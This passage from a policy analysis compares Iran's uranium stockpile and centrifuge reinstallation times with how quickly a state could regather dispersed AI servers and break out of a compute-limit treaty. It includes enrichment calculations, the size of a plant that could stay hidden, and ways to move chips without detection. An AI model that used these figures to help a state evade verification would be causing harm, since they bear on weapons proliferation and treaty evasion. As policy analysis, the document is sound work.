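The agency's next available assessment is a confidential report dated November 13, 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes its director general, Rafael Grossi, as writing that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The agency also does not know where another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium is.

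The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels.

CNA reports that in March Grossi said his agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved. These educated guesses may well be right, but satellite images of vehicles at a tunnel entrance cannot show what is inside the vehicles. By November, 17 months had passed since the inspections stopped, compared with a detection goal of one month and a conversion time of one to three weeks.

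One proposal is to move the uranium out of Iran. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has offered, as part of a peace deal, to store it at the Ulba plant, which the Americans emptied in 1994.

### Comparison with the reference fleet

The table compares these loads with eight-GPU H100 servers. The uranium's packed weights depend on the assumptions above, and the figure for Iran covers only the cylinders.

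| Load | Unpacked | Packed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One significant quantity, as 90 percent enriched metal | 28 kg | 2 to 4 tonnes | 1 truck |
| Iran's 60 percent stock, as UF6 | 650 kg | 1.3 tonnes | 1 truck |
| Project Sapphire | 2.2 tonnes | 45 to 90 tonnes | 2 C-5 aircraft |
| 100 H100 servers | 13 tonnes | 19 tonnes | 3 trucks |
| Reference fleet, 12,500 H100 servers | 1,630 tonnes | 2,390 tonnes | 285 trucks |

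Packed for travel, the reference fleet weighs roughly 600 to 1,300 times as much as a significant quantity of uranium, about one bomb's worth. Without packaging, the ratio is about 58,000. Comparing the whole fleet with a significant quantity is fair only if the agreement's compute limit is high. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 100 servers could complete a prohibited run in 15 days, which is within the conversion time for uranium compounds. Those servers weigh five to ten times as much as the drums of uranium.

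Dispersal would also do much less to slow the collection of uranium. Suppose Iran's 60 percent stock were spread equally over 125 sites. Each would hold about 2 kg of uranium-235, so a state would need the contents of 12 sites for a significant quantity. At an hour per stop and half an hour of driving between stops, one vehicle could collect it in 18 hours. With a vehicle at every site, the state could gather the uranium from all 125 within a day or two in a country of moderate size. The servers at 125 sites could also be on the road within days, but reinstalling them would then take weeks.

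Fissile material is the smaller load, but its radiation helps inspectors find it. Detectors at a border crossing or a factory gate can pick up uranium and plutonium at close range, although they are little use for finding a truck somewhere in a large country. Chips emit no radiation, and Sastry and colleagues note that this makes them harder to detect at ports and borders. The IAEA also takes environmental samples at the places it inspects, and particles of enriched uranium can reveal past work there. A hall that once held H100s has no comparable residue, so inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, seals and cameras to establish which chips had been there and whether any had left.

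A few servers in a van would therefore be harder to detect at a checkpoint than the same weight of uranium. Moving the entire fleet would be harder to hide, because hundreds of truckloads would have to converge on a site that draws about 142 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites could detect the traffic and probably the heat from the cooling equipment, and people at the dispersed sites would notice the empty racks. Other states would have a good chance of detecting the move while it was under way, whereas a truck carrying Iran's whole stock could finish its journey between two satellite passes.

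## Moving and restarting centrifuge cascades

Iran would have to run its 60 percent enriched uranium through centrifuges again to reach the 90 percent suited to a weapon. A state can shut down centrifuges, move them to another site and restart them, much as it can with AI chips. Analysts have argued for years about how long that would take, because the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran's surplus centrifuges in storage instead of destroying them.

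### How a centrifuge and a cascade work

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder, called a rotor, that spins in a vacuum inside a sealed casing. Operators feed it UF6 gas. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier than those containing uranium-235, so the spin presses them harder against the wall. A slow circulation along the rotor carries the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom. One pipe draws off the product, which has a little more uranium-235 than the feed, and another draws off the depleted remainder, called tails.

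Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, is a copy of Pakistan's P-1. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) describes an aluminum rotor 180 cm long and about 10 cm across. Its wall moves at 350 meters a second, or roughly a thousand turns a second. A centrifuge's theoretical output rises with the fourth power of this speed, and its real output with about the square, so designers run rotors close to the speed at which the material would fail. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that each machine holds only a few grams of gas. If the gas condenses, the rotor goes out of balance and crashes.

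A single centrifuge enriches uranium gas only slightly and handles a few milligrams a second, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Machines side by side in one stage increase the flow, and each further stage raises the enrichment. The cascade that Iran started in 2006 had 164 IR-1s in 15 stages and enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent, a level used in reactor fuel. Its newer cascades have up to 174 machines. Reaching weapons grade takes 30 to 40 stages with first-generation machines, or repeated passes through shorter cascades.

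### Separative work and enrichment time

Separative work measures the effort of splitting uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part:

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The result is also in kilograms, which analysts call separative work units (SWU). The time then follows from the number of machines:

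enrichment time in years = SWU needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

This works like the training compute formula, with SWU in place of floating-point operations. Glaser calculates that producing 1 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.72 percent uranium-235, takes 165 SWU. The 28 kg in one significant quantity therefore takes about 4,620 SWU. The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s. If each produced 1 SWU a year, they would need about 11 months.

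Most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so a state that starts with enriched feed finishes much sooner. The table shows this for the 5,060 IR-1s and for a single cascade of 174 IR-6s, a newer Iranian model. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) estimates that an IR-6 produces 5.8 times as much as an IR-1.

| Feed | Uranium needed as feed | SWU for 28 kg at 90 percent | Time with 5,060 IR-1s | Time with one IR-6 cascade |
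|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 7,840 kg | 4,620 | 11 months | 4.6 years |
| 3.5 percent | 900 kg | 1,500 | 3.6 months | 18 months |
| 20 percent | 147 kg | 290 | 3 weeks | 3.5 months |
| 60 percent | 49 kg | 63 | 4.5 days | 23 days |

The first two rows use Glaser's figures, and the others apply the formula with tails of 3.5 and 20 percent. Iran has demonstrated the effect. In mid-2024, two IR-6 cascades at its Fordow plant made 5.7 kg of 60 percent uranium a month from 5 percent feed, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Faragasso and Stricker, 2024). Iran switched the feed to 20 percent that December, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the new output at more than 34 kg a month.

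The output of each machine is less certain. Glaser's model gives about 2.5 SWU a year for a P-1, but Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, puts the actual performance of Iran's IR-1s at 0.75 to 1. At 2.5 SWU a year, the 11 months in the table would fall to 4.4. All these times assume the machines are already running in a suitable arrangement, so a state that had to move them first would need longer.

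### Taking a cascade apart and restarting it

To move a cascade, a crew first stops the gas feed and lets the rotors slow down. Long rotors vibrate strongly at certain speeds, and a machine that runs above those speeds must pass through them when it slows down and again when it restarts. Wood and colleagues warn that centrifuges are prone to fail at both times. Pumps then remove the remaining UF6, which takes less than an hour because each machine holds so little. Shutting down a server is much safer, and the nearest equivalent to removing the gas is draining the coolant from a liquid-cooled rack.

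Next the crew disconnects the pipes and seals every opening, because moisture reacting with leftover UF6 can corrode the rotor or leave deposits that unbalance it. The rotor stands on a small pivot, with a magnetic bearing at the other end, so the crew must lock the rotor in place or pack it separately to protect the pivot and bearing from jolts. A server has cables instead of gas pipes, and its only moving parts are usually fans, so it needs less protection.

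If a centrifuge with its casing weighs 50 to 100 kg, a guess based on its dimensions, a 174-machine cascade weighs 9 to 17 tonnes without crates or piping, and one truck could carry it. A hundred H100 servers on their pallets weigh slightly more.

At the new site, technicians bolt the casings to a firm, level frame and rebuild the piping. Each machine has three gas connections, for feed, product and tails, so the cascade has over 500 joints that must hold a vacuum. Technicians then pump out the air and check for leaks. Mounting and piping correspond to racking and cabling in a server hall, but air-cooled servers have no equivalent of the vacuum work.

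After that, technicians balance any rotors they have taken apart, bring the machines up to speed and let in gas. At first they recombine the product and tails instead of collecting them, a step called passivation. Servers have no equivalent of balancing or passivation either. In Glaser's simulations, a cascade of P-1s settles within 24 to 48 hours of a change in feed. Operators use this period to adjust the flows and find faulty machines, which is much the same purpose that burn-in and network tests serve in a data center.

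Centrifuges have one advantage over servers in that a plant can start each cascade, a complete unit of 174 machines, as soon as it is ready. A large training run, by contrast, may need thousands of servers on one network.

Moving a cascade also gives a state a chance to change its piping. A plant designed for reactor fuel can make weapons-grade uranium without changes if operators send the product through the cascades again. Glaser calculates that 12 ordinary cascades run this way could turn 3.5 percent uranium into 105 to 110 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, but they would use 90 kg of feed for each kilogram of product. Cascades connected in a purpose-built series would use only 32 kg. Wood and colleagues estimate that replacing the pipework in an existing plant could add weeks or months. A state that has taken its cascades apart must rebuild the piping anyway, so it can choose the more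 efficient arrangement.

### Iran's centrifuges in storage

Iran began dismantling centrifuges on October 18, 2015. In about four weeks it removed 4,112 IR-1s from Hall A at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, or 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. It also removed 160 of the newer IR-2m machines there and 258 IR-1s at Fordow. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* notes that none of these had been enriching uranium, so the crews started with the machines that were easier to remove. By January 16, 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect, about 11,400 centrifuges had left the halls at Natanz, an average of 126 a day since October 18.

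Those machines moved only to Hall B of the same plant. Fordow's surplus had to go by road to Natanz, about 150 km away, and the deal allowed Iran a year for this. The IAEA (2017) verified on January 15, 2017, the day before the deadline, that Iran had finished. Iran had no reason to hurry, so the year is weak evidence of how fast it could have made the move.

The IAEA monitored the stored machines continuously until February 2021, when Iran ended its cooperation under the deal. Iran had the agency's remaining monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. The agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has made and still holds, and says it cannot restore that knowledge. Albright and colleagues report that Iran is believed to have taken IR-1s from the store since then, in unknown numbers. Supervised storage lasted about five years, and supervised storage of AI chips would also depend on continued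 cooperation.

### Disputes over reinstallation time

The deal aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. The 11 months in the table is close to that, but it assumes Iran would use only the 5,060 centrifuges it could keep running. About 13,000 more were in storage, and Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them there during a breakout.

Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a 2015 commentary, agrees that Iran would use the stored machines but argues that installing, balancing and spinning thousands of them would be slow. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the next year. At the second year's rate of about 16 a day, installing 13,000 would take over two years. The commentary adds that rushed mechanical work tends to break centrifuges and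 that inspectors would quickly notice so much activity. The past rate is a weak guide, though, because sanctions may have slowed Iran's production of new machines, whereas the stored machines are already built.

Heinonen took the opposite view in July 2016, after Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Iran could restore its old capacity within 45 days. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Heinonen calls this plausible because Iran had stored the machines intact with their piping, cooling systems and electronics, and had experience with over 20,000 centrifuges. Reinstalling 11,400 machines in 45 days means about 250 a day. Iran had removed them at half that rate, and removal is easier, so 45 days looks optimistic even for a well-prepared crew.

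In 2022, when American and Iranian negotiators were discussing reviving the deal, Misztal and Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America explicitly included reinstallation in their estimates. They assumed that Iran would again put its surplus machines in storage.

| Step | With Iran's centrifuges in February 2022 | After Iran's planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from storage and reinstall | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
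| Enrich to 3.67 percent | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Reconfigure the cascades | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Enrich to 20 percent | 4.7 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Enrich to 90 percent | 1.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 26.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |

Misztal and Ruhe give totals of 6.5 and 4.8 months, apparently counting four weeks to a month, which is about 6.0 and 4.4 calendar months. The three weeks they allow for reinstallation seem to be a round assumption, since the same period covers 3,068 stored machines in one case and 4,936 in the other, or 146 and 235 a day. The two weeks for reconfiguration are also shorter than the weeks or months that Wood and colleagues expect for new pipework. If both steps took twice as long, the total would rise by five weeks, but enrichment would still be the longest part of the first estimate.

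Installation speed matters more when the machines are better. The blog post *Coming Up Short* estimates that if Iran started from the 2015 limits and added two cascades of IR-1s a month, it would need about nine months, or closer to a year once reconfiguration is included. If it added six cascades a month and each machine produced 6 SWU a year, it would need only four to five months. Even with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium at the start, it would need six to seven months, provided it had the machines on hand. Newer chips would similarly make dispersal less effective, since one GB300 rack has the capacity of about 23 H100 servers.

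Critics disagreed about what to do with the surplus. Misztal and Ruhe wanted Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges or ship them abroad. The Brookings commentary opposed destroying the IR-1s. It argued that Iran would then demand the right to manufacture replacements for worn-out machines, and that this legitimate production could hide illegal production.

### Installation rates since 2024

Iran quickly filled part of its Fordow enrichment plant with centrifuges in June 2024. It told the IAEA on June 9 and 10 that it would install eight cascades of 174 IR-6 centrifuges each within three to four weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report*. On June 11, inspectors found two cascades complete and four more under way. Free Malaysia Today's *Iran installs new uranium-enriching centrifuges* (2024) reports that four were installed by June 23. All eight were in place by the time of the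 IAEA's August report.

The hall was close to being a prepared site. Iran had announced an expansion there in November 2022 and had begun preparing for more centrifuges well before June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reacting to Censure, Iran Expands Enrichment Activities*. Iran had also probably started on the first two cascades before it notified the IAEA.

The next table compares this with other rates.

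| Period or estimate | Work | Centrifuges | Centrifuges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011–November 2012 | Installation | 5,000 | 14 |
| November 2012–November 2013 | Installation | 6,000 | 16 |
| October–November 2015 | Removal at Natanz and Fordow | 4,530 | 162 |
| June 2024, as announced | Installation at Fordow | 1,392 | 50 to 66 |
| May–August 2024 | Installation at all sites | 3,200 | 35 |
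| August 2024–February 2025 | Installation at all sites | 2,750 | 15 |
| Misztal and Ruhe's first estimate | Reinstallation from storage | 3,068 | 146 |
| Salehi's claim | Reinstallation from storage | 11,400 | 250 |

The rates for 2024 and 2025 come from counts of advanced centrifuges: nearly 7,400 in May 2024 (Institute for Science and International Security, 2024), nearly 10,600 in August 2024 (Albright and colleagues), and nearly 13,355 in February 2025 (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). *Coming Up Short* dates the rate of six cascades a month to 2025, but that rate fits the summer of 2024 better. Iran installed 19 full cascades that summer, compared with seven in the quarter before the IAEA's May 2025 report.

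Many of these machines stood idle. On May 28, 2025, almost a year after the rapid installation at Fordow, three of the eight cascades still awaited passivation. Iran had also not reinstalled the station that supplies gas to that part of the plant and collects the product. Iran had given the IAEA no start date in June 2024, so it may have left the cascades idle for political reasons. The delay therefore doesn't measure how hard the cascades were to start, but installation rates alone overstate how quickly Iran brought new capacity into use.

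The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. To break out today, Iran would have to use stored or newly built centrifuges, and the IAEA does not know how many of these Iran has.

### Hidden plants and the movement of centrifuges

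*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that large movements of centrifuges and other nuclear assets across borders are "relatively easy to notice". This is reasonable for thousands of machines leaving a store that inspectors watch, but the record gives much less reason to expect that smaller movements would be noticed.

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya through a black-market network. Iran received its first parts in 1987, and its enrichment program stayed secret until an outside group exposed it in August 2002. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. Two years later, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges. Iran's Fordow site also began in secret. According to the Institute for Science and International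 Security (2025), Iran designed it to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapons-grade uranium.

Libya planned a plant of 5,832 centrifuges and received parts through Khan's network. In October 2003, Western governments stopped one large shipment of centrifuge parts by diverting the ship BBC China to Italy. Libya gave up the program that December. In January 2004, an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and components from Libya's nuclear and missile programs, and a ship took a much larger load in March. Packing went quickly because Libya cooperated, much of the equipment was unassembled, and nobody intended to run it again.

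Most of the smuggled cargo in these cases was parts, so the cases don't show whether other states would notice complete cascades being moved. In a more recent case involving complete machines, Albright and colleagues could not tell whether the roughly 1,740 IR-2m centrifuges that appeared at Natanz in mid-2024 were new or came from a secret store.

A finished plant can be just as hard to find. Wood and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 first-generation centrifuges, enough to turn low-enriched uranium into weapons-grade material, could fit in a 500-square-meter building. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a restaurant kitchen, so this one would draw around 80 kilowatts. Satellites could not pick out its heat, and its gas leaks would be undetectable more than a few kilometers away.

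With uranium enriched to 60 percent, an even smaller plant would be enough. Albright and colleagues warn that Iran could secretly install three or four advanced cascades and bring diverted uranium to them. They estimate that four cascades could make the first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in about a week, which is close to the six days the formula gives for 28 kg. At the assumed weight, four cascades total 35 to 70 tonnes, or a few truckloads.

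*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that older IAEA inspections repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities because they concentrated on declared ones. But in each of those cases, other states discovered the weapons program, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. A slow program leaves years for someone to leak it or for foreign intelligence to find it, whereas a state that already has spare centrifuges and uranium enriched to 60 percent needs only weeks to enrich enough for a bomb.

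### Fissile material, cascades and AI servers compared

The table compares one bomb's worth of uranium, one advanced cascade and 100 H100 servers, and includes the reference fleet where the difference in scale matters. The restart time for a cascade is an estimate. At the pace announced for Fordow, crews would install 174 machines in three or four days, then need time for vacuum work, passivation and settling.

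| | Fissile material | Centrifuge cascade | AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant unit | 28 kg of 90 percent uranium metal | 174 IR-6s | 100 eight-GPU H100 servers |
| Mass | 2 to 4 tonnes packed | 9 to 17 tonnes without crates or piping (assumed) | 19 tonnes packed; 2,390 for the fleet |
| Use at a prepared site | Bomb components in 7 to 10 days | One bomb's worth from 60 percent uranium in 23 days | 10^24 FLOP in 15 days |
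| Fragility | Low, but crews must keep containers apart | High, especially rotors, bearings and seals | Moderate, mainly connectors and heatsinks |
| Site preparation | Workshop for uranium metal | Gas piping, vacuum pumps, feed and withdrawal equipment | Power, cooling and network; about 1.1 megawatts, or 142 for the fleet before cooling |
| Restart time | None | One to three weeks; months for thousands of machines | A few days; 19 to 63 days for the fleet |
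| Detectability in transit | Hard to find at a distance; radiation detectable close up | Hard to find in one truck; used machines carry uranium traces | Hard to find in a few trucks; easy for the whole fleet |
| Replaceability | Months of enrichment | A state with designs, workshops and materials can build more | Few factories can make advanced chips |

Servers are easier to move than centrifuges in most respects. They tolerate rougher handling, fit standard racks and contain no toxic gas. A customs officer would also have little reason to question a shipment of a hundred servers, while a crate of centrifuge rotors would be hard to explain. A state that needs only 100 servers could probably have them running sooner than a cascade.

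Chips lose this advantage as the prohibited run gets larger. A state with 60 percent enriched uranium can enrich enough for a bomb with one truckload of centrifuges, and the plant can run on a small workshop's power supply. The reference fleet needs far more trucks and power. A hundred servers draw about 14 times as much power as the hidden plant of 2,000 centrifuges, although a commercial data center could easily accommodate them.

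Chips are also much harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran built thousands of centrifuges under sanctions, using a design from the 1960s and 1970s, and it could manufacture more after an accident or an attack. Most states cannot make an H100, so they probably could not replace any lost in transit unless they had spares or could still buy chips abroad.

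## How much delay separation adds

Because loading, carriage and installation overlap, the time a state needs to gather its dispersed chips is roughly:

reassembly time ≈ days to load the first shipment + days in transit + number of servers ÷ servers installed a day

Suppose the first shipment takes two days to load, including the time to find crews and trucks. A 4,000 km journey with two drivers takes about three days, and a prepared site installs 500 servers a day. For the 12,500 servers of the reference fleet:

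2 + 3 + 12,500 ÷ 500 = 30 days

Distance accounts for three of the 30 days and installation for 25. A full burn-in and a test of the whole network would add a few days, regardless of how far the servers traveled.

### Sites, distance and installation rate

The table repeats the calculation for other distances and rates, assuming two days of loading in each case. The rates of 200 and 650 servers a day come from the two readings of xAI's Colossus project. No company has clearly reached 2,000 servers a day.

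| Servers installed a day | 500 km by road | 4,000 km by road | Three weeks by sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65 days | 68 days | 86 days |
| 500 | 28 days | 30 days | 48 days |
| 650 | 22 days | 24 days | 42 days |
| 2,000 | 9 days | 11 days | 29 days |

If the site installs 500 servers a day, doubling the 4,000 km journey adds three days, while halving the installation rate adds 25 days. Distance is important only if the servers go by sea or the site can install them unusually fast.

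The number of sites has little effect as long as servers leave them faster than the destination can install them. Ten sites with five crews each can pack about 2,400 servers a day, and 125 sites with one crew each working around the clock can pack 6,000. Both rates are well above the 500 a day that the destination can install, so the total stays at about 30 days. Even with 6,250 sites of two servers each, 285 trucks could be filled in three days instead of two, and the total would rise to 31 days.

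Very small sites cause a serious delay only if the state is also short of trucks. With 30 trucks instead of 285, each truck would have to make about ten trips. Collecting the chips would then take about two months from ten large sites and about three months from 6,250 tiny ones. A large country could avoid this delay by hiring more trucks.

An agreement would therefore add more delay by preventing states from keeping large, powered, empty halls, which take months or years to build, than by moving the sites farther apart.

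### Adding the training run

Breakout time also includes the training run. Earlier examples assumed 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. The ones here assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent, which is more typical of large training runs and 2.5 times slower. On this basis, one H100 performs about 3.42 × 10^19 operations a day, so:

training days = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × 3.42 × 10^19)

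The reference fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 7 hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP, 29 days for 10^26 and 146 days for 5 × 10^26.

If the state gathers the whole fleet before it starts training, the 30 days of reassembly make up almost all of the breakout time for the smallest of these runs. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, reassembly and training take about equally long. For the largest run, dispersal would lengthen breakout by about a fifth, from 146 days to 176.

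### Moving only part of the fleet

A state that wanted only the smallest run would have little reason to spend a month gathering chips for seven hours of training. It could start sooner with fewer chips. Moving more chips shortens the training but lengthens the installation, so the total time is shortest at some intermediate number.

Let n be the number of chips the state moves and r the number it can install in a day. Let W be the work the run requires in chip-days, where one chip-day is a day's work by one H100. Then:

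days to install and train = n ÷ r + W ÷ n

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives:

best n = √(r × W)

shortest time = 2 × √(W ÷ r)

At 500 servers a day, r is 4,000 chips a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,300 chip-days, so the state would finish soonest with about 10,800 chips. Installation and training would then take 2.7 days each, or 5.4 in total. With two days of loading and three of transit, the state would have its model in a little over ten days.

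The state could finish even sooner by training while it installs the chips. If every chip started work on arrival, the number of working chips would rise steadily, and the chip-days completed after t days would be r × t² ÷ 2. The small run would then take 3.8 days after the first delivery instead of 5.4. In practice, the software would have to pause training to add new servers, and faulty machines would cause interruptions, so the run would probably take between 3.8 and 5.4 days.

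| Training run | Fleet already together | Whole fleet moved first | Best number moved first | Training during installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 30 days | 10 days (10,800 chips) | 9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 33 days | 22 days (34,200 chips) | 17 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 59 days | 59 days (all chips) | 47 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146 days | 176 days | 176 days (all chips) | 164 days |

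At this installation rate, separation adds 9 to 30 days, depending on the size of the run and how well the state overlaps the work. For runs above about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the best number of chips to move is larger than the reference fleet, so the state would move the whole fleet.

Slower installation would lengthen the delay less than proportionally, because the shortest time depends on the square root of the installation rate. Cutting the rate from 500 servers a day to 200 raises the shortest time from 5.4 days to 8.6. Progress in algorithms would shorten the delay. After one year of the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need a third of that. The state would move about 62,000 chips instead of 100,000 and finish in 36 days instead of 59.

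The small run would also be much harder to notice than a move of the whole fleet. Its 10,800 chips are in 1,350 servers, which fill 31 trucks and draw about 15 megawatts before cooling. The state could take them from the nearest 14 sites of 100 servers each. If those sites were all within 500 km, the total would fall to about eight days.

These calculations also imply a limit on how large a dispersed site can safely be. A site with 800 H100s would need 37 days to complete 10^24 FLOP alone, so a state in a hurry would gain by bringing in chips from other sites. A site with more than about 2,800 could finish in ten days with only its own chips. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, dispersing chips to sites of that size or larger would therefore add no delay beyond the time each site needs for training.

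### Notice periods and deadlines

Whether 10 or 30 days is long enough depends on how fast other states can respond. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains deadlines that suggest what its drafters considered feasible. It requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the agreement's technical body must approve the transfer first. The table compares this and other periods in the draft with what a state that started with a dispersed reference fleet could do if it ignored the rules.

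| Provision of the draft | Time allowed | What a violator could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Access for a challenge inspection | 24 hours | Begin loading |
| Clarification of another party's concern | 5 days | Deliver the first servers |
| Notice of a chip transfer | 14 days | Finish a run of 10^24 FLOP |
| Update of the chip register | 90 days | Finish a run of 10^26 FLOP |
| Consolidation of all covered clusters | 120 days | Complete three-fifths of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
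| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | Finish two runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 14-day notice gives inspectors time to prepare for lawful transfers, but a state that has decided to break out will not give notice. The rule still helps because a truck leaving without approval violates it, so inspectors don't have to work out what the state intends. One weakness is the exception for emergency transfers, which parties only have to report as soon as practicable. A state could claim that a fire or security threat had forced it to move servers, and perhaps gain a few days before others rejected the excuse.

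The 120-day deadline applies to the lawful gathering of chips at the start of the agreement. It is four times the estimate for the reference fleet, but the task is larger because governments first have to find and record every covered cluster, while a state gathering supervised chips already knows where they are. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need until about day 100 to find all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents, and up to two years to find the smallest ones.

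Consolidation could also give a violator cover. During those 120 days, trucks full of servers would be normal, and inspectors would have to check that each truck went where it was supposed to. Dispersing a fleet that had been in a few data centers would create the same problem.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that a state should give four months' notice before withdrawing. The notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and starts building a data center. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is due to take 12. Four months' notice is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

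The 12-month notice period in the draft by Scher and colleagues addresses a different risk, that the departing state itself will build a dangerous AI system. During that period, the state must hand over its covered chips or make them permanently inoperable. If it complied, how quickly it could have gathered them would no longer matter.

Dispersal complicates Finke's proposal. If members had to wait until the four-month notice period ended to start gathering their chips, they would need another month before they could train on the whole fleet, and the outsider might already have finished its data center. Letting them gather chips during those four months would solve this, but it would also let a state with bad intentions reassemble its fleet legally.

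### How much warning other states would have

The time that matters to other governments is what remains after they have learned what is happening and agreed that it is a violation. Under the draft agreement, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A challenge inspection could follow a day later. If inspectors reported the first missing server immediately and every step ran on schedule, the inquiry would take about six days.

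If the fleet were dispersed, other governments would have about four days left after the inquiry to respond to a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would otherwise finish before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, dispersal would increase the time left from 23 days to 53, and for 5 × 10^26 FLOP from 140 days to 170. Dispersal therefore makes the largest practical difference for runs of around 10^26 FLOP, where it more than doubles the time available. For much larger runs, other states have months to respond even if the fleet is already together.

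The inquiry could easily take longer. The draft requires the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own violation. The two countries would also monitor each other independently and could still do so after a veto, but a veto would make it harder to convince third countries of a violation.

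Ten to 30 days is also short compared with the time most diplomatic pressure takes to work. Under the draft, governments are generally expected to try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council before they use force, although it allows exceptions when time is short. Sanctions usually take months to have any effect. A state that expected to finish training in ten days might well endure them, but a cyberattack or a military strike could stop the run in time.

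The extra time has little value if nobody can or will act. Finke assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that the members cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure and that the main consequence of a violation is damage to the violator's reputation. In that case, other states could use the delay to restart their own AI development, but if their chips were dispersed too, they would need the same month to reassemble them. They would fall behind by the number of days they took to notice the violation and decide what to do.

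### The case for and against dispersal

The best argument for dispersal is that a state has to move its chips together, as well as expel the inspectors, before it can start a large run. Crews have to empty racks in front of the inspectors' cameras, and any of the many people involved could warn another government. The chips also can't be used while they are on the road.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless favor consolidation because it makes chips easier to watch and disable. They add that this should deter violations, because a state has less reason to break the agreement if it expects others to disable its chips at once. Inspectors at a consolidated site can also confirm that idle chips are switched off, which would take many more people at 125 sites.

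More sites also give a dishonest government more opportunities to remove chips secretly. Taking one server from each of 125 sites would give it 1,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Careful inspectors should notice a missing server, but the government would need only a small deception at each site, such as a false repair record, to hide the removal. It could also take 125 servers from a consolidated facility, but inspectors would have fewer exits to watch.

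The two sides are partly concerned with different violations. Dispersal is more useful against a state that breaks the agreement openly, because it adds work between the decision to break it and the training run. Consolidation is better against secret diversion. Consolidation also helps against an open violation if other states can disable the site before the run finishes, but they would have to respond almost automatically to stop a seven-hour run.

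Chips that other states could switch off remotely would reduce the need for this choice. Scher and colleagues say that centralization might not be necessary if chips could be monitored reliably in another way. They cite an estimate that developing controls that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and think that adding them to existing chips could take one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips. Other states could then disable chips in a truck as well as in a data center, provided the violator could not remove the controls first.

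Both arrangements would delay a country by far less than the decade or more that Scher and colleagues think it might need if the chips and their supply chain were gone. They concede that breakout time may be too short if the chips are kept, but they do not think the longer delay clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips.

### Disabling the destination

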